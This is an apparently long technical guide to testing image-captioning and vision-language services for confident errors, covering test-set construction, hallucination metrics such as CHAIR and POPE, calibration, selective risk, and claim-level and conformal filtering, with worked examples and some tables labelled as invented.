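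Sighted photographers usually delete their failed pictures, so collections gathered from the web contain few of them, but blind photographers can't check a picture before they send it. Gurari, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind*, collected 39,181 photos that users of VizWiz, a phone app, had submitted to learn what was in front of them. Each photo went to five people, who could either caption it or mark it as too poor to recognise.

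Nobody used that option for 68.5% of the photos. At least three of the five people used it for about 9%, and all five used it for 2.2%. The photos differed from COCO's in content as well as quality. About 63% contained text, and only 54% of the 3,000 most common words in their captions were also among the 3,000 most common in COCO's.

Three captioning models trained on COCO were tested on VizWiz, a set of photos taken by blind people, and scored 19 to 20 on CIDEr, which measures similarity to human captions. The same designs scored 48 to 61 after training on VizWiz photos. The best of them scored 66 on photos that no one had marked as too poor to caption, and 43 on photos that three or four people had marked that way. These systems are old, but the gaps show that a good result on clean photos doesn't guarantee a good result on everyday phone photos.

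The study left the "too poor to recognise" replies out of training, so the captioners had no examples of abstaining to learn from. It also left them out of the scoring, which meant a photo that all five people marked as too poor to recognise had no reference caption and no effect on the result. A customer's test needs such photos, with an abstention as the correct output. CaptionBot abstained once in Hartup's set, replying that it couldn't really describe an image from the horror game *Silent Hill 2*.

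### An ordinary caption for a strange picture

The sheep and parrot examples suggest that a confident error often describes an unusual scene as if it were ordinary, and that a caption may well be correct even if it sounds odd. The counting tests support the first point, because models that got an altered picture wrong usually gave the answer that would have been correct for the unaltered one.

Sisto's list is consistent with this. None of its giraffes, surfboards or toothbrushes appear in the 67 captions that CaptionBot introduced with more confidence. Those captions mostly mention doors, trees, graffiti and vases, though the pizza on top of a tree is an exception. Of the 42 different captions in that group, 17 begin with "a painting", which is at least partly right.

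The GDELT Project's *The Limitations Of Multimodal Large Language Models*, an undated test of an unnamed model, reports a similar case without scores. The picture, from Russian television, evidently showed a protest sign about gay rights. Asked seven times to describe it, the model described a tabby cat on a windowsill three times and a field of wheat once, both commonplace subjects. It expressed no doubt and even gave the windowsill's width as about 12 inches.

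Some wrong captions don't fit this pattern. Scott Davert's smart glasses reported a Chinese garden in his living room, which was a strange caption for an ordinary picture. The counting tests also don't measure how certain a caption would have sounded, because each answer was a bare number or a choice from a list. They used only pictures with an obvious usual answer, so they can't show what share of a live service's confident errors are of this type. The claim holds for unusual scenes, but nobody has established it for captions in general.

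That is enough to rule out screening captions with a language model that reads each one without the picture and rejects the implausible ones. Suppose a service captions 1,000 pictures, 50 of them unusual. The figures for the unusual pictures are based on CounterCount's averages, rounded, and the other figures are invented.

| Pictures | Right, sounds ordinary | Right, sounds odd | Wrong, sounds ordinary | Wrong, sounds odd |
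|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 ordinary | 900 | 0 | 45 | 5 |
| 50 unusual | 0 | 25 | 20 | 5 |

The filter rejects 35 captions, and 25 of them are right. The overall error rate falls from 75 in 1,000 (7.5%) to 65 in 965 (6.7%), so a manager who watched only that number would think the filter was working. But the service still publishes captions for 20 unusual pictures, and all 20 captions are wrong.

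A service may already contain a filter like this. Microsoft's 2016 confidence model used the probability of the wording as one input, so a low score could partly reflect unusual wording. A tester can check whether correct captions of unusual scenes score lower than correct captions of ordinary ones.

### Build a test set of unusual pictures

A useful test set covers each kind of failure with pictures like those the service will receive. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) sorts visual anomalies into five families: unexpected objects, attributes, relations or actions, uses, and settings. The table adapts these and adds the other problems described above.

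| What is unusual | Example picture | Wrong output to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Object | ice cream in a microwave | leftovers in a microwave |
| Attribute | a traffic light with green at the top | a red light at the top |
| Relation or action | a man standing beside a horse | a man riding a horse |
| Use | soup with a fork in it | a bowl of soup with a spoon |
| Setting | a sheep in a kitchen | a dog in a kitchen |
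| Something missing | an empty hillside pasture | sheep grazing |
| Number | a chair with three legs | no mention of the missing leg |
| Rare object | an unfamiliar farm tool | a more familiar tool |
| Artwork or drawing | an abstract painting | a cake or a kite |
| Photo quality | a medicine bottle, badly blurred | any definite description |

The work can then go in this order.

1. Start with real pictures. Search the archive, or pictures that users have agreed to share, for scenes that surprise the staff. Choose them before running the service. A set made up of known failures will exaggerate the error rate, as ROME's PowerPoint check would if someone read it that way. Add a random sample of ordinary pictures for comparison.

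2. Fill the gaps with staged photos, which are often quick to make: a toy on a tray, an odd object in a fridge. Use edited pictures where staging is impossible. Change one thing at a time and keep the original, so that a failure on the altered version alone points to the change. Include removals as well as additions, since CounterCount's models did worse on them.

3. Have people inspect every edited picture. Image generators have the same habits as captioners: when Vo and colleagues asked one for an Audi logo with five rings, it often drew the usual four. Raters in the ROME study gave pictures with erased objects 3.33 out of 4 for naturalness, against about 1.4 for pictures with pasted ones, so erasing is the better choice if the test should resemble real use.

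4. Write the answers down before anyone sees a caption. For each picture, record what is there, which details a caption must mention, and what the usual wrong answer would be. Two people should do this separately, and a picture they can't agree on should leave the set or move to the group where the service ought to abstain. Add one or two absent objects that suit the scene. An archive with reliable tags can find these by counting which objects occur together.

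5. Make the blurred copies at the size the model receives. Vankadaru and DuTell found that blur on a full-size image had almost no effect on three models, because their software then shrank the picture to 224 or 336 pixels and removed most of the blur. A tester who overlooked this would conclude that the service copes well with poor photos. If the provider doesn't publish the size, try several strengths of blur and look at shrunken copies to see whether it survives. Include some blank and wholly unrecognisable frames.

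6. Run the service exactly as users will, with the same prompt, settings and file format. Don't ask "Is there an eagle on his shoulder?" if the product only ever asks for a description. Save the caption, any score, the date and the model version. If the output varies, run each picture several times. Agreement between runs doesn't prove a caption right, as the repeated tabby cat shows.

7. Mark each caption as correct, as the usual wrong answer, or as some other failure, following Sun and colleagues. The middle group shows how much of the trouble comes from the prior. For wrong captions, note the type of error as well. *HalDec-Bench* uses seven: object, attribute, number, text, relation, location and direction. Omissions need an eighth.

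8. Collect about 50 pictures for each family that matters. If the service gets 20 of 50 wrong, the estimate is 40%, with a margin of about 14 percentage points either way. With ten pictures the margin would be about 30 points, too wide to compare two services. Report the families separately, because a combined figure mostly reflects how many pictures of each kind the tester happened to collect.

9. Keep the set private and add to it. Pictures on the public web can end up in a model's training data, and a later version may then do well on them without having improved on anything else. When a user reports a bad caption, put a new picture of the same kind into the set, and rerun everything whenever the provider changes the model.

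## Measure how often captions are wrong and whether the score shows it

A test run produces captions and scores but no error rate. To get one, someone has to mark each caption right or wrong, and the rate depends on the rule they follow.

### Decide what counts as wrong

Take the earlier photo of a woman feeding a large dog beside a wooden fence, and suppose the dog is black.

| Kind of failure | Example caption | Count it as wrong? |
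|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | a woman feeding a goat | yes |
| Invented object | a woman and a child feeding a dog | yes |
| Wrong attribute | a woman feeding a white dog | yes |
| Misleading omission | a wooden fence in a field | yes, if the caption had to mention the woman or the dog |
| Correct but useless | an outdoor scene | no, but keep a separate count |

Useless captions need their own count because a service could otherwise reach an error rate of zero by describing everything as "an outdoor scene". *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) similarly counts invented claims and missing facts separately on 160 pictures with human-written captions, to find out whether training has improved a model's perception or only led it to make fewer claims.

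*Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2021) marks each caption from 1 to 5 on precision, which is the accuracy of what it states, and on recall, which is how much of the important content it covers. The overall mark is the average of the two, minus penalties for faults such as bad grammar. "There is something on something" gets 5 for precision and 1 for recall, an average of 3. For a picture of an otter with two frisbees, "a dog on the beach with two pink and yellow frisbees" gets 3 for precision and 5 for recall, an average of 4.

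The wrong caption therefore scores higher than the useless one. That may suit a photo-sharing site, but a customer deciding which captions to publish without review should keep the two marks separate. The rubric's test for recall, which is to consider what picture the caption would lead someone to imagine, is still useful for judging omissions. "A wooden fence in a field" suggests an empty field, so leaving out the woman and the dog is misleading.

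The scheme in *Room for improvement in automatic image description* (van Miltenburg and Elliott, 2017) is a good model for recording the kinds of error. One person marked 1,014 captions from a single system as accurate or inaccurate. A caption counted as accurate if it fit the picture, even if it did not describe it fully. The same person then gave each inaccurate caption one or more of 20 error types, arranged in four groups: people, subject, object and general.

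At least one error appeared in 812 captions (80%), and 264 (26%) were completely wrong. The next most common errors were in the colour of clothing (195), the activity (168), the type of clothing (104) and gender (98). The guidelines reserved "generally unrelated" for captions beyond repair, usually those with more than two or three kinds of error, so such a caption counted as one error instead of several. The scheme has no category for omissions, so a customer would need to add one.

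Those rates are out of date. Newer ones are hard to interpret without knowing the kind of picture and whether sentences or whole captions were counted. *HalDec-Bench* found errors in 6.5% of GPT-5's sentences, and in 26.6% of those from ShareGPT, an older captioner. If a caption had eight sentences, each with an independent 6.5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.935⁸, or 42%. In *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted whole captions by Gemini 3 Pro, which averaged about 200 words, and found errors in 26% of those for nature photos and 90% of those for film posters. They had chosen pictures likely to cause mistakes, so everyday rates may be lower.

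### Why similarity to human captions can reward an error

Marking captions by hand is slow, so researchers often compare them automatically with reference captions, which people wrote for the same pictures. BLEU and CIDEr make this comparison using only the text, not the picture. BLEU counts the short word sequences that a caption shares with the references. CIDEr does something similar but gives more weight to sequences that are rare in the collection.

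Suppose the reference caption is "a woman feeding a dog beside a wooden fence". The wrong caption "a woman feeding a goat beside a wooden fence" shares eight of its nine words with the reference. The correct caption "a lady gives her dog a treat outdoors" shares three of its eight. In BLEU's simplest form, which counts matching single words, the wrong caption scores 0.89 and the correct one 0.38.

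*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) shows the same effect in real captions for a photo of a woman on the phone. "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" scored 0.87 on CIDEr, although the photo had no bench. "A woman is talking on a cell phone" scored 0.54. Training one captioner, TopDown, to maximise CIDEr raised its score from 107.6 to 117.2 and the share of its captions with an invented object from 8.4% to 13.6%.

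Berger and colleagues tested the metrics on machine captions that people had corrected. A useful metric should score the corrected version higher than the original. The usual form of BLEU did so in 49.8% of pairs and CIDEr in 54.3%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

These metrics also miss omissions. Kasai and colleagues describe a photo of a burst fire hydrant whose spray makes a rainbow. Two machine captions left out the rainbow and scored 139 and 205 on CIDEr, while a human caption that mentioned it scored 121. A customer can therefore learn little about how often the captions are wrong from a high BLEU or CIDEr score in a provider's documentation.

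### Check for invented objects with CHAIR and POPE

Rohrbach and colleagues proposed CHAIR to measure object hallucination directly. It has two forms:

CHAIRᵢ = invented objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with an invented object / all captions

The program makes each word singular and uses a list of synonyms to match it to one of COCO's 80 object classes. It then checks whether that object appears in COCO's labels for the picture or in the human captions. In the bench caption, "woman" counts as a person, so the caption mentions a person, a phone and a bench. One of these three objects is invented, so CHAIRᵢ is 1/3, or 0.33. CHAIRₛ for this single caption is 1 because it contains an invented object.

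CHAIR doesn't check colours, actions, numbers or omissions, or any object outside the 80 classes. If a captioner describes a surfer in a green wetsuit as "a dinosaur on a surfboard", CHAIR checks only the surfboard, which is in the image, and the caption gets a perfect score of 0.

The prompt also affects how often captions are wrong. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked LLaVA for "a short caption" and found an invented object in 32.7% of the results. Asking for "a brief description" raised this to 62.7%. The captions also grew from 64 to 91 words on average, so comparing two services by CHAIR requires captions of similar length.

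Li and colleagues proposed POPE as a steadier alternative. A model answers six questions, such as "Is there a chair in the image?", about each of 500 COCO pictures. The right answer is "yes" for three and "no" for the other three. The absent objects are chosen in one of three ways: at random, from the most common objects in the collection, or from the objects that most often appear with those in the picture. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models they tested, was 88.7% accurate with random objects and 74.4% accurate with the last kind, which is the hardest.

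POPE's main measure, F1, combines precision and recall. Here precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of objects present that get a "yes":

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67 even though it ignores the picture. One of the five models did this on two of the three versions. POPE therefore also reports the share of "yes" answers, which should be near 50%.

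Answering questions is a different task from captioning, so Li and colleagues checked whether two models' answers matched their captions. Of 2,748 objects that the models had said were absent, only five appeared in their captions. This agreement is reassuring for common objects in COCO photos, but POPE still can't detect a wrong colour or a person left out of the caption.

### Metrics that need no reference caption

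Some metrics compare the caption with the picture itself. *CLIPScore* (2021) uses CLIP, a network that turns pictures and sentences into vectors (lists of numbers), and measures how close the two vectors are in direction. In Berger and colleagues' test, it gave the corrected caption the higher score 80.8% of the time, far more often than BLEU or CIDEr did.

CLIPScore does much worse on small differences, such as "goat" in place of "dog". *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics* (2023) paired correct captions with wrong ones that used nearly the same words, and CLIPScore failed to rank the correct one higher in 46% of cases.

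CLIPScore also doesn't account for where a picture appears, although a sculpture in a park needs a fuller description in an article about sculpture than in one about photographic composition. *ContextRef* (Kreiss, Zelikman and colleagues) tested several such metrics on alt text from Wikipedia, including versions with shuffled words, false names or irrelevant sentences. No metric passed all the checks, though further training helped.

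A vision-language model can act as the judge instead. In *FLEUR*, Lee, Park and Kang (2024) had LLaVA grade captions from 0 to 1 and explain each grade. When one caption in a pair had an object swapped for a wrong one, LLaVA gave the correct caption the higher grade 96.8% of the time. But planted errors are easier to find than real ones. When Wang and colleagues asked models to mark the wrong words in long captions, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 66% of the wrong words in planted errors and 12% in real ones.

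*HalDec-Bench* measured model judges by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct sentence gets a higher grade than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gets 50%. GPT-4o reached 76% on ShareGPT's captions but only 58% on its own captions. The judges also graded the opening sentences of captions too generously and often missed wrong numbers and directions. A customer who uses a model as a judge should choose a different model from the captioner and have people check a sample of its verdicts.

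Papers from 2026 still use the older tests but add others. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* uses CHAIR and POPE on 500 COCO pictures. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* adds AMBER, a set of 1,004 pictures labelled for attributes and relations as well as objects. *CapProbe* has a language model answer questions about the scene from the caption alone, which also exposes omissions. *CycleCap* uses a test that scores number, colour, position and written text separately. *Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning* combines several metrics with human checks because no single metric covers every kind of error.

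Automatic metrics are an easy way for a customer to notice that a new model version behaves differently. The error rate should come from people who compare captions with the customer's own pictures.

### Test the score against the marked captions

Once people have marked the captions, the customer can sort them by score. The table shows an invented test of 1,000 captions. For each score band, the last three columns show the results if the customer publishes every caption in that band and the bands above it.

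| Score | Captions | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Errors published | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and above | 300 | 9 | 97% | 30% | 9 | 3.0% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 300 | 24 | 92% | 60% | 33 | 5.5% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 200 | 40 | 80% | 80% | 73 | 9.1% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 120 | 48 | 60% | 92% | 121 | 13.2% |
| below 0.2 | 80 | 56 | 30% | 100% | 177 | 17.7% |

The overall error rate is 17.7%. The table also lets us check whether the scores are calibrated and whether they separate right captions from wrong ones.

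You can answer the first question with a reliability diagram. *VL-Calibration* (2026) builds one by dividing the scores into ten equal bands and plotting the average score in each band against the share of right answers. Calibrated scores fall on the diagonal, and points below it mean the scores are too high. Suppose the average score in each of the five bands above is the middle of the band: 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. All five points lie above the diagonal, so these scores are too low. For example, captions that score about 0.5 are right 80% of the time.

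Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. *TimeSpot* (2026) gives the standard formula, which in words is:

ECE = sum over all bands of (share of captions in the band) × |share right − average score|

For the invented test:

ECE = 0.30 × 0.07 + 0.30 × 0.22 + 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.12 × 0.30 + 0.08 × 0.20 = 0.199

The scores are off by about 20 percentage points on average, so a customer who read 0.5 as a 50% chance of being right would be badly misled. The scores are still good for sorting, because the share of correct captions falls steadily from band to band. Conversely, a service that gave every caption a score of 0.823 would have an ECE of 0 in this test, since 82.3% of the captions are correct, but no threshold could separate the good captions from the bad.

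*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 2,000 questions about pictures with an average confidence of 0.999, but only 55.6% of its answers were right, giving an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.443. Every answer fell in the top confidence band, so a threshold of 0.9 would have let all the errors through.

Coverage and selective risk show how well the scores separate correct captions from wrong ones. With a threshold of 0.6, the service publishes 600 of the 1,000 captions without review, so coverage is 60%. Of these 600, 33 are wrong (nine that scored 0.8 or more and 24 that scored from 0.6 up to 0.8), so the selective risk is 33/600, or 5.5%. The other 400 go to reviewers, and 144 of them are wrong.

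These figures also have a margin of error. For 33 errors in 600 captions, it is about 1.8 percentage points either way, so the true risk could plausibly be between 3.7% and 7.3%.

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold. It stays low until coverage is high if the scores rank correct captions above wrong ones, and is flat at the overall error rate if the scores are useless. The area under the curve summarises this, and lower is better. Joining the five points in the table with straight lines, and assuming a risk of 3% below 30% coverage, gives an area of about 6.2%. Useless scores would give 17.7%. Even perfect scores, which would rank all 177 wrong captions last, would give about 1.7%, because those captions are still published at full coverage.

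The area includes thresholds that nobody would choose, so *Knowing When to Answer* (2026) also reports the highest coverage that keeps the risk within a limit, such as 5% or 10%. In the table, a limit of 10% allows 80% coverage. A limit of 5% rules out the threshold of 0.6, and the next threshold listed gives only 30% coverage. Finer bands would probably show a threshold in between that meets the 5% limit with far higher coverage.

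### Score ordinary and unusual pictures separately

The 5.5% is an average over everything the service published. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 pictures were unusual scenes, and the errors divided like this:

| Pictures | Number | Wrong overall | Published at 0.6 | Wrong among those | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 950 | 152 (16%) | 580 | 21 | 3.6% |
| Unusual | 50 | 25 (50%) | 20 | 12 | 60% |
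| All | 1,000 | 177 (17.7%) | 600 | 33 | 5.5% |

For ordinary pictures, the threshold cuts the error rate from 16% to 3.6%. For unusual ones, the error rate rises from 50% to 60%, so captions above the threshold are wrong more often than those below it. Unusual scenes account for 5% of the pictures but more than a third of the published errors, and the combined figures don't show this.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found the same pattern in real classifiers. As the threshold rose, average accuracy improved, but accuracy for the worst-off group could fall. This risk was greatest when a model relied on misleading associations, as a captioner does when it reports sheep because the image contains grass. Even when accuracy improved for every group, it improved most for the groups where it was already high.

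Twenty published captions are too few for a precise estimate, since the margin of error around 60% is about 21 points either way. A test set with extra unusual scenes makes the estimate more precise but the combined error rate too high. The customer should calculate each group's risk separately, then weight it by the group's share of published captions in real use. In this example, 580/600 × 3.6% + 20/600 × 60% again gives 5.5%.

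The separate test must be new to every part of the system. Rohrbach and colleagues tested captioners on combinations of objects that were absent from their training captions. The share of TopDown's captions with an invented object rose from 8.4% to 11.3%. Another captioner seemed to improve, from 7.4% to 6.2%, but its object detector had been trained on the test pictures.

### When the labellers disagree

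Every figure so far depends on people having marked the captions correctly. Van Miltenburg and Elliott had a second person mark 100 of their captions. One labeller marked 86 as inaccurate and the other 81, and 79 captions were on both lists. They also agreed that 12 were accurate, so they gave the same verdict on 91%.

That sounds better than it is, because two people who each call most captions wrong will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

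κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 0.86 × 0.81 + 0.14 × 0.19 = 0.72, which gives a kappa of 0.67. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

The two labellers agreed much less about the type of error, and only about half of one labeller's types matched the other's. If a caption mentions "a red shirt" and the woman is wearing a black shirt and a red skirt, either the colour or the garment could be the mistake. The count of wrong captions is therefore more reliable than the breakdown by type.

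Kasai and colleagues report higher kappas, 0.86 for precision and 0.82 for recall, but their second labeller was checking the first one's marks. People who can see an earlier verdict are likely to agree with it more often. Labellers should work separately and without seeing the confidence score, since they could accept a doubtful caption after seeing a score of 0.95.

Some captions cannot be clearly judged right or wrong, for example when the object is too small to identify. *HalDec-Bench* lets labellers mark these "unknown" and leaves them out of its results. A customer should at least report how many there are. If 12 of the 600 published captions were unknown and 33 of the other 588 were wrong, the selective risk would lie between 5.5% (33/600) and 7.5% (45/600).

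Established tests have faulty labels too. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) rechecked POPE's 500 pictures. Where the official answer was "yes", 9.3% of the labels were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. One picture labelled "motorcycle" showed a scooter. After the corrections, the model with the best average F1 score fell to tenth of 17.

Wrong labels especially distort tests of confidence, because when the model is right and the label is wrong, a good confidence score is high and the test counts the answer as a confident mistake. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that accepts some answers about a picture after a single look. POPE's labels marked 234 of these answers as wrong. With corrected labels, 137 were right and 41 were too ambiguous to count, leaving 56 wrong answers. The corrections reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve from 3.11% to 0.78% for one version of the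 system.

A customer should therefore have a third person recheck every high-scoring caption that the labellers marked wrong, which in the invented test means nine captions in the top band. The same person should also recheck a sample of the 291 marked right, because correcting mistakes among the nine alone can only make the service look better. The sample should be mixed in with the nine so that the earlier verdicts aren't obvious.

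## Get a better signal of doubt than the supplied score

If a service's score doesn't separate right from wrong among the marked captions, the customer can compute another signal. Some methods need the probability of every word, while others need only the picture and the caption. The customer can test each method on the marked captions, using AUROC or a risk-coverage curve.

Most published tests used small open models, such as LLaVA-1.5 from 2023, because researchers can inspect their internal workings. The results are therefore better for comparing methods than for predicting how well a current commercial service will perform.

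### Score the words that matter

In *Simple Token-Level Confidence Improves Caption Correctness*, Petryk and colleagues fed a picture and a finished caption into a captioning model and recorded the probability it gave each word. The caption can come from any source, so a customer whose captioning service returns only text can check its captions with an open captioning model. Each caption takes one pass through the model.

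They used the method to choose among 25 candidate captions from beam search. Starting with the most probable caption, the program looked up the lowest word probability for each object mentioned. If any object's probability fell below a threshold, the program moved on to the next candidate. They had set the threshold on other pictures so that at least 99% of the objects that passed were in the picture. For their largest model, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 2.79% to 1.81%.

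A small network trained to estimate whether each word was right brought the share down to 1.74%. It changed the chosen caption for about a quarter of the pictures, and among those the share fell from 6.78% to 2.81%. Some replacements were vaguer, such as "vehicle" instead of "car". When no candidate passed, the program kept the original caption, but a customer could abstain or defer instead.

The check covered only COCO's object classes. Word probabilities were a much worse guide to how objects relate. In one test, the model had to match two captions to two pictures. The captions used the same words in a different order, so one might describe a mug in grass and the other grass in a mug. The model chose the right picture for both captions in 27% of cases, barely above the 25% expected by chance. People did so in 88.5%.

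A wrong word that the language prior makes probable also passes, such as "goat" at 0.90 for the photo of the woman feeding a dog. Scoring the same words again with a blank picture can help:

grounding = average ln P(word | picture) − average ln P(word | blank picture)

Suppose "woman" has a probability of 0.90 with the photo and 0.20 without it. Its grounding is ln(0.90/0.20), or 1.50. If "goat" has 0.90 with the photo and 0.80 without it, its grounding is only 0.12, which suggests that the word came from the rest of the sentence.

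In *Look Again Before You Abstain*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,440 statements about whether an object was in a picture. The blank-picture comparison reached an AUROC of 84%, against 81% for the plain word probabilities. It reached only 57% on statements about left and right, because removing the picture makes "left of" and "right of" equally unsupported. Using a mirrored picture instead of a blank one raised this to 77%, because mirroring makes a true "left of" statement false. Turning pictures upside down to test "above" and "below" gave 50%, no better than guessing, probably because upside-down scenes are too unfamiliar to the model.

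Comparisons of this kind are most useful alongside an ordinary confidence score. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) found that errors were most common when a model was unsure and its answer depended little on the picture. But in a substantial group of errors, the model was confident even though its answer depended little on the picture, and a confidence threshold alone would miss these.

The gain may be limited to errors that come from language. To identify these errors, *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) checked whether the model wrote the same wrong word for a blank picture. Detectors with access to the model's internals beat text-only detectors on these errors, but not necessarily on others. If the model misclassifies a baggy green wetsuit as a dinosaur from its appearance, the word "dinosaur" may still appear well grounded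 in the image.

### Ask again, and ask other models

A customer who receives only text can request several captions of the same picture and measure how far they agree. The wording will vary even when the meaning doesn't, so the comparison has to be between meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a measure for this. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the steps: collect K replies, put two replies in the same group if each implies the other, and compute

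H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where p₁ is the share of replies in the first group, and so on. Dividing H by ln K puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose ten short captions name the animal in the photo as a dog six times, a goat three times and a sheep once. H is then 0.90, or 0.39 after dividing by ln 10. If all ten say "goat", H is 0.

It's better to split long captions into single claims and count how many captions support or contradict each one. Comparing whole captions would put "a woman feeding a dog beside a fence" and "a woman feeding a dog" in different groups, because the first implies the second but not the other way round, even though they don't conflict. Counting claims can also expose omissions. If three captions out of ten mention a child, a reviewer should check the image for one.

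Farquhar and colleagues state that semantic entropy detects only arbitrary errors, where the model gives a different wrong answer each time. A model that makes the same mistake every time gets a score of 0, the same as a model that is right. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) gives a programming example in which one model wrote three different programs that all left out the same final step.

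One remedy is to vary the picture as well. The method in *HEDGE* (2025) compares semantic entropy on the clean picture with semantic entropy on a disturbed copy. Another remedy is to use several models. In the programming study, different models often made different mistakes, so mixing their outputs restored some of the missing disagreement.

But models can share a bias, especially if they were trained on similar pictures and text. Suppose three models each give a wrong caption for 20% of pictures. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.8% of pictures. If they share a tendency to mention a goat when a picture shows a fence, all three can be wrong on nearly 20%, and comparing their captions will reveal no disagreement.

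Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, measured this with 17 vision-language models answering questions about pictures. The correlation between two models' results was 0.67 on average within a family, such as the Qwen2.5 models, and 0.53 between families. A standard formula converts n correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

independent votes = n / [1 + (n − 1) × correlation]

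Five models from one family therefore count as about 1.4 independent votes, and five from different families as about 1.6, so choosing different suppliers helps only a little. Bugaud used a different calculation and estimated that all 17 models together count as about 2.9 independent votes. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right but the majority outvoted it.

Models also share errors on tasks without pictures. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so most of the vote's errors were on questions that some model had answered correctly. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* gives cases in which three separately trained models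 ignored the picture and reached the same wrong answer with high confidence.

A customer can check for shared bias before paying for several models. A small set of altered pictures, like the animals with an extra leg that Vo and colleagues made, is enough to show whether the models make the same mistakes. The most important result is the share of errors on which every model agrees, because looking for disagreement between models can't reveal those errors.

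### Check one claim at a time

A long caption can contain nine true statements and one false one. Splitting it into claims lets a system check each one against the picture. For example, "A woman feeding a goat beside a wooden fence" can be split into at least four claims: the picture shows a woman, it shows a goat, the woman is feeding the goat, and a wooden fence is beside them.

Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026), in *IntroConformal*, gave each claim back to the model that had written the description and asked whether it was true, yes or no. They used the probabilities of the two answers as a score:

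score = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

The table gives the AUROC of this score and two alternatives on descriptions of COCO pictures. The CLIP score measures how well a claim matches the picture.

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 63% | 52% |
| Average probability of the claim's words | 61% | 61% |
| Yes-or-no check | 82% | 70% |

The yes-or-no check did best on all five models tested, though it worked less well on the newer ones. Qwen3-VL-8B's false claims still averaged a score of 0.77, compared with 0.93 for its true ones. A model that mistook the dog for a goat when it wrote the caption will often repeat the mistake when it checks the claim. A different model is a better checker if it doesn't share the bias.

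The check takes one extra model call per claim, plus a call to split the description into claims. It works best with a provider that returns the probabilities of "yes" and "no", because a plain "yes" could mean a probability of 0.55 or 0.99. It can't find omissions, since a caption that leaves out the woman contains no claim about her.

### Remove claims until an error limit holds

Claim scores still need a threshold. Conformal methods set one from marked examples in a way that guarantees a limit on errors, under certain assumptions. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models*, applied the idea to picture descriptions in a system named ConfLVLM. For a limit of 10%, it works like this:

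1. Describe 400 calibration pictures, split the descriptions into claims, score every claim, and mark it right or wrong.
2. For each picture, find the lowest threshold that would remove every wrong claim.
3. Sort the 400 thresholds from low to high and take number 361, which is 401 × 0.9 rounded up.
4. For each new picture, delete the claims that score at or below that threshold, and join the rest into a description.

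A new picture also has a lowest safe threshold, although nobody knows it. If the picture comes from the same source as the other 400, its threshold is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the order. The chance that it is no higher than number 361 is at least 90%, and in that case the filter removes every wrong claim. The guarantee holds even if the claim score is poor, but a poor score makes the filter delete more true claims.

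Before filtering, 87.8% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions contained at least one error. Filtering with a CLIP score reduced this to about 10% and removed 95% of the false claims. But according to Atabuzzaman and colleagues' comparison, only 34% of the claims that ConfLVLM removed were false, and 57% of the descriptions lost every claim.

An empty description counts as free of errors, which makes the 10% easy to misread. Of 100 pictures, about 10 get a description with an error, 57 get an empty one, and 33 get an error-free one. Users would see 43 descriptions, 10 of them with an error, so the selective risk is about 23%. A customer who wants a limit on selective risk needs a method that guarantees that limit.

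Atabuzzaman and colleagues used their yes-or-no score in a related filter, which limits the average share of false claims in a description. The filter removed every claim from only 25% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions and from none of Qwen3-VL-8B's. On average, 5.4% of the claims left in a LLaVA-1.5 description were false, again counting an empty description as 0%.

Their guarantee is weaker than their results, because it has to allow for luck. With n calibration pictures and a permitted failure rate of δ, the safety margin for a single threshold is

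margin = √[ln(1/δ) / (2n)]

For 400 pictures and δ = 0.1, this margin is 5.4 percentage points, so a threshold meets a 10% target only if no more than 4.6% of claims were false in the calibration set. But the method tries up to 20,000 thresholds, and one could pass by chance. Allowing for that raises the margin to 12.4 points. The guaranteed limit on false claims is therefore 17%, with 90% probability, although the target was 10%. More calibration pictures would narrow the gap.

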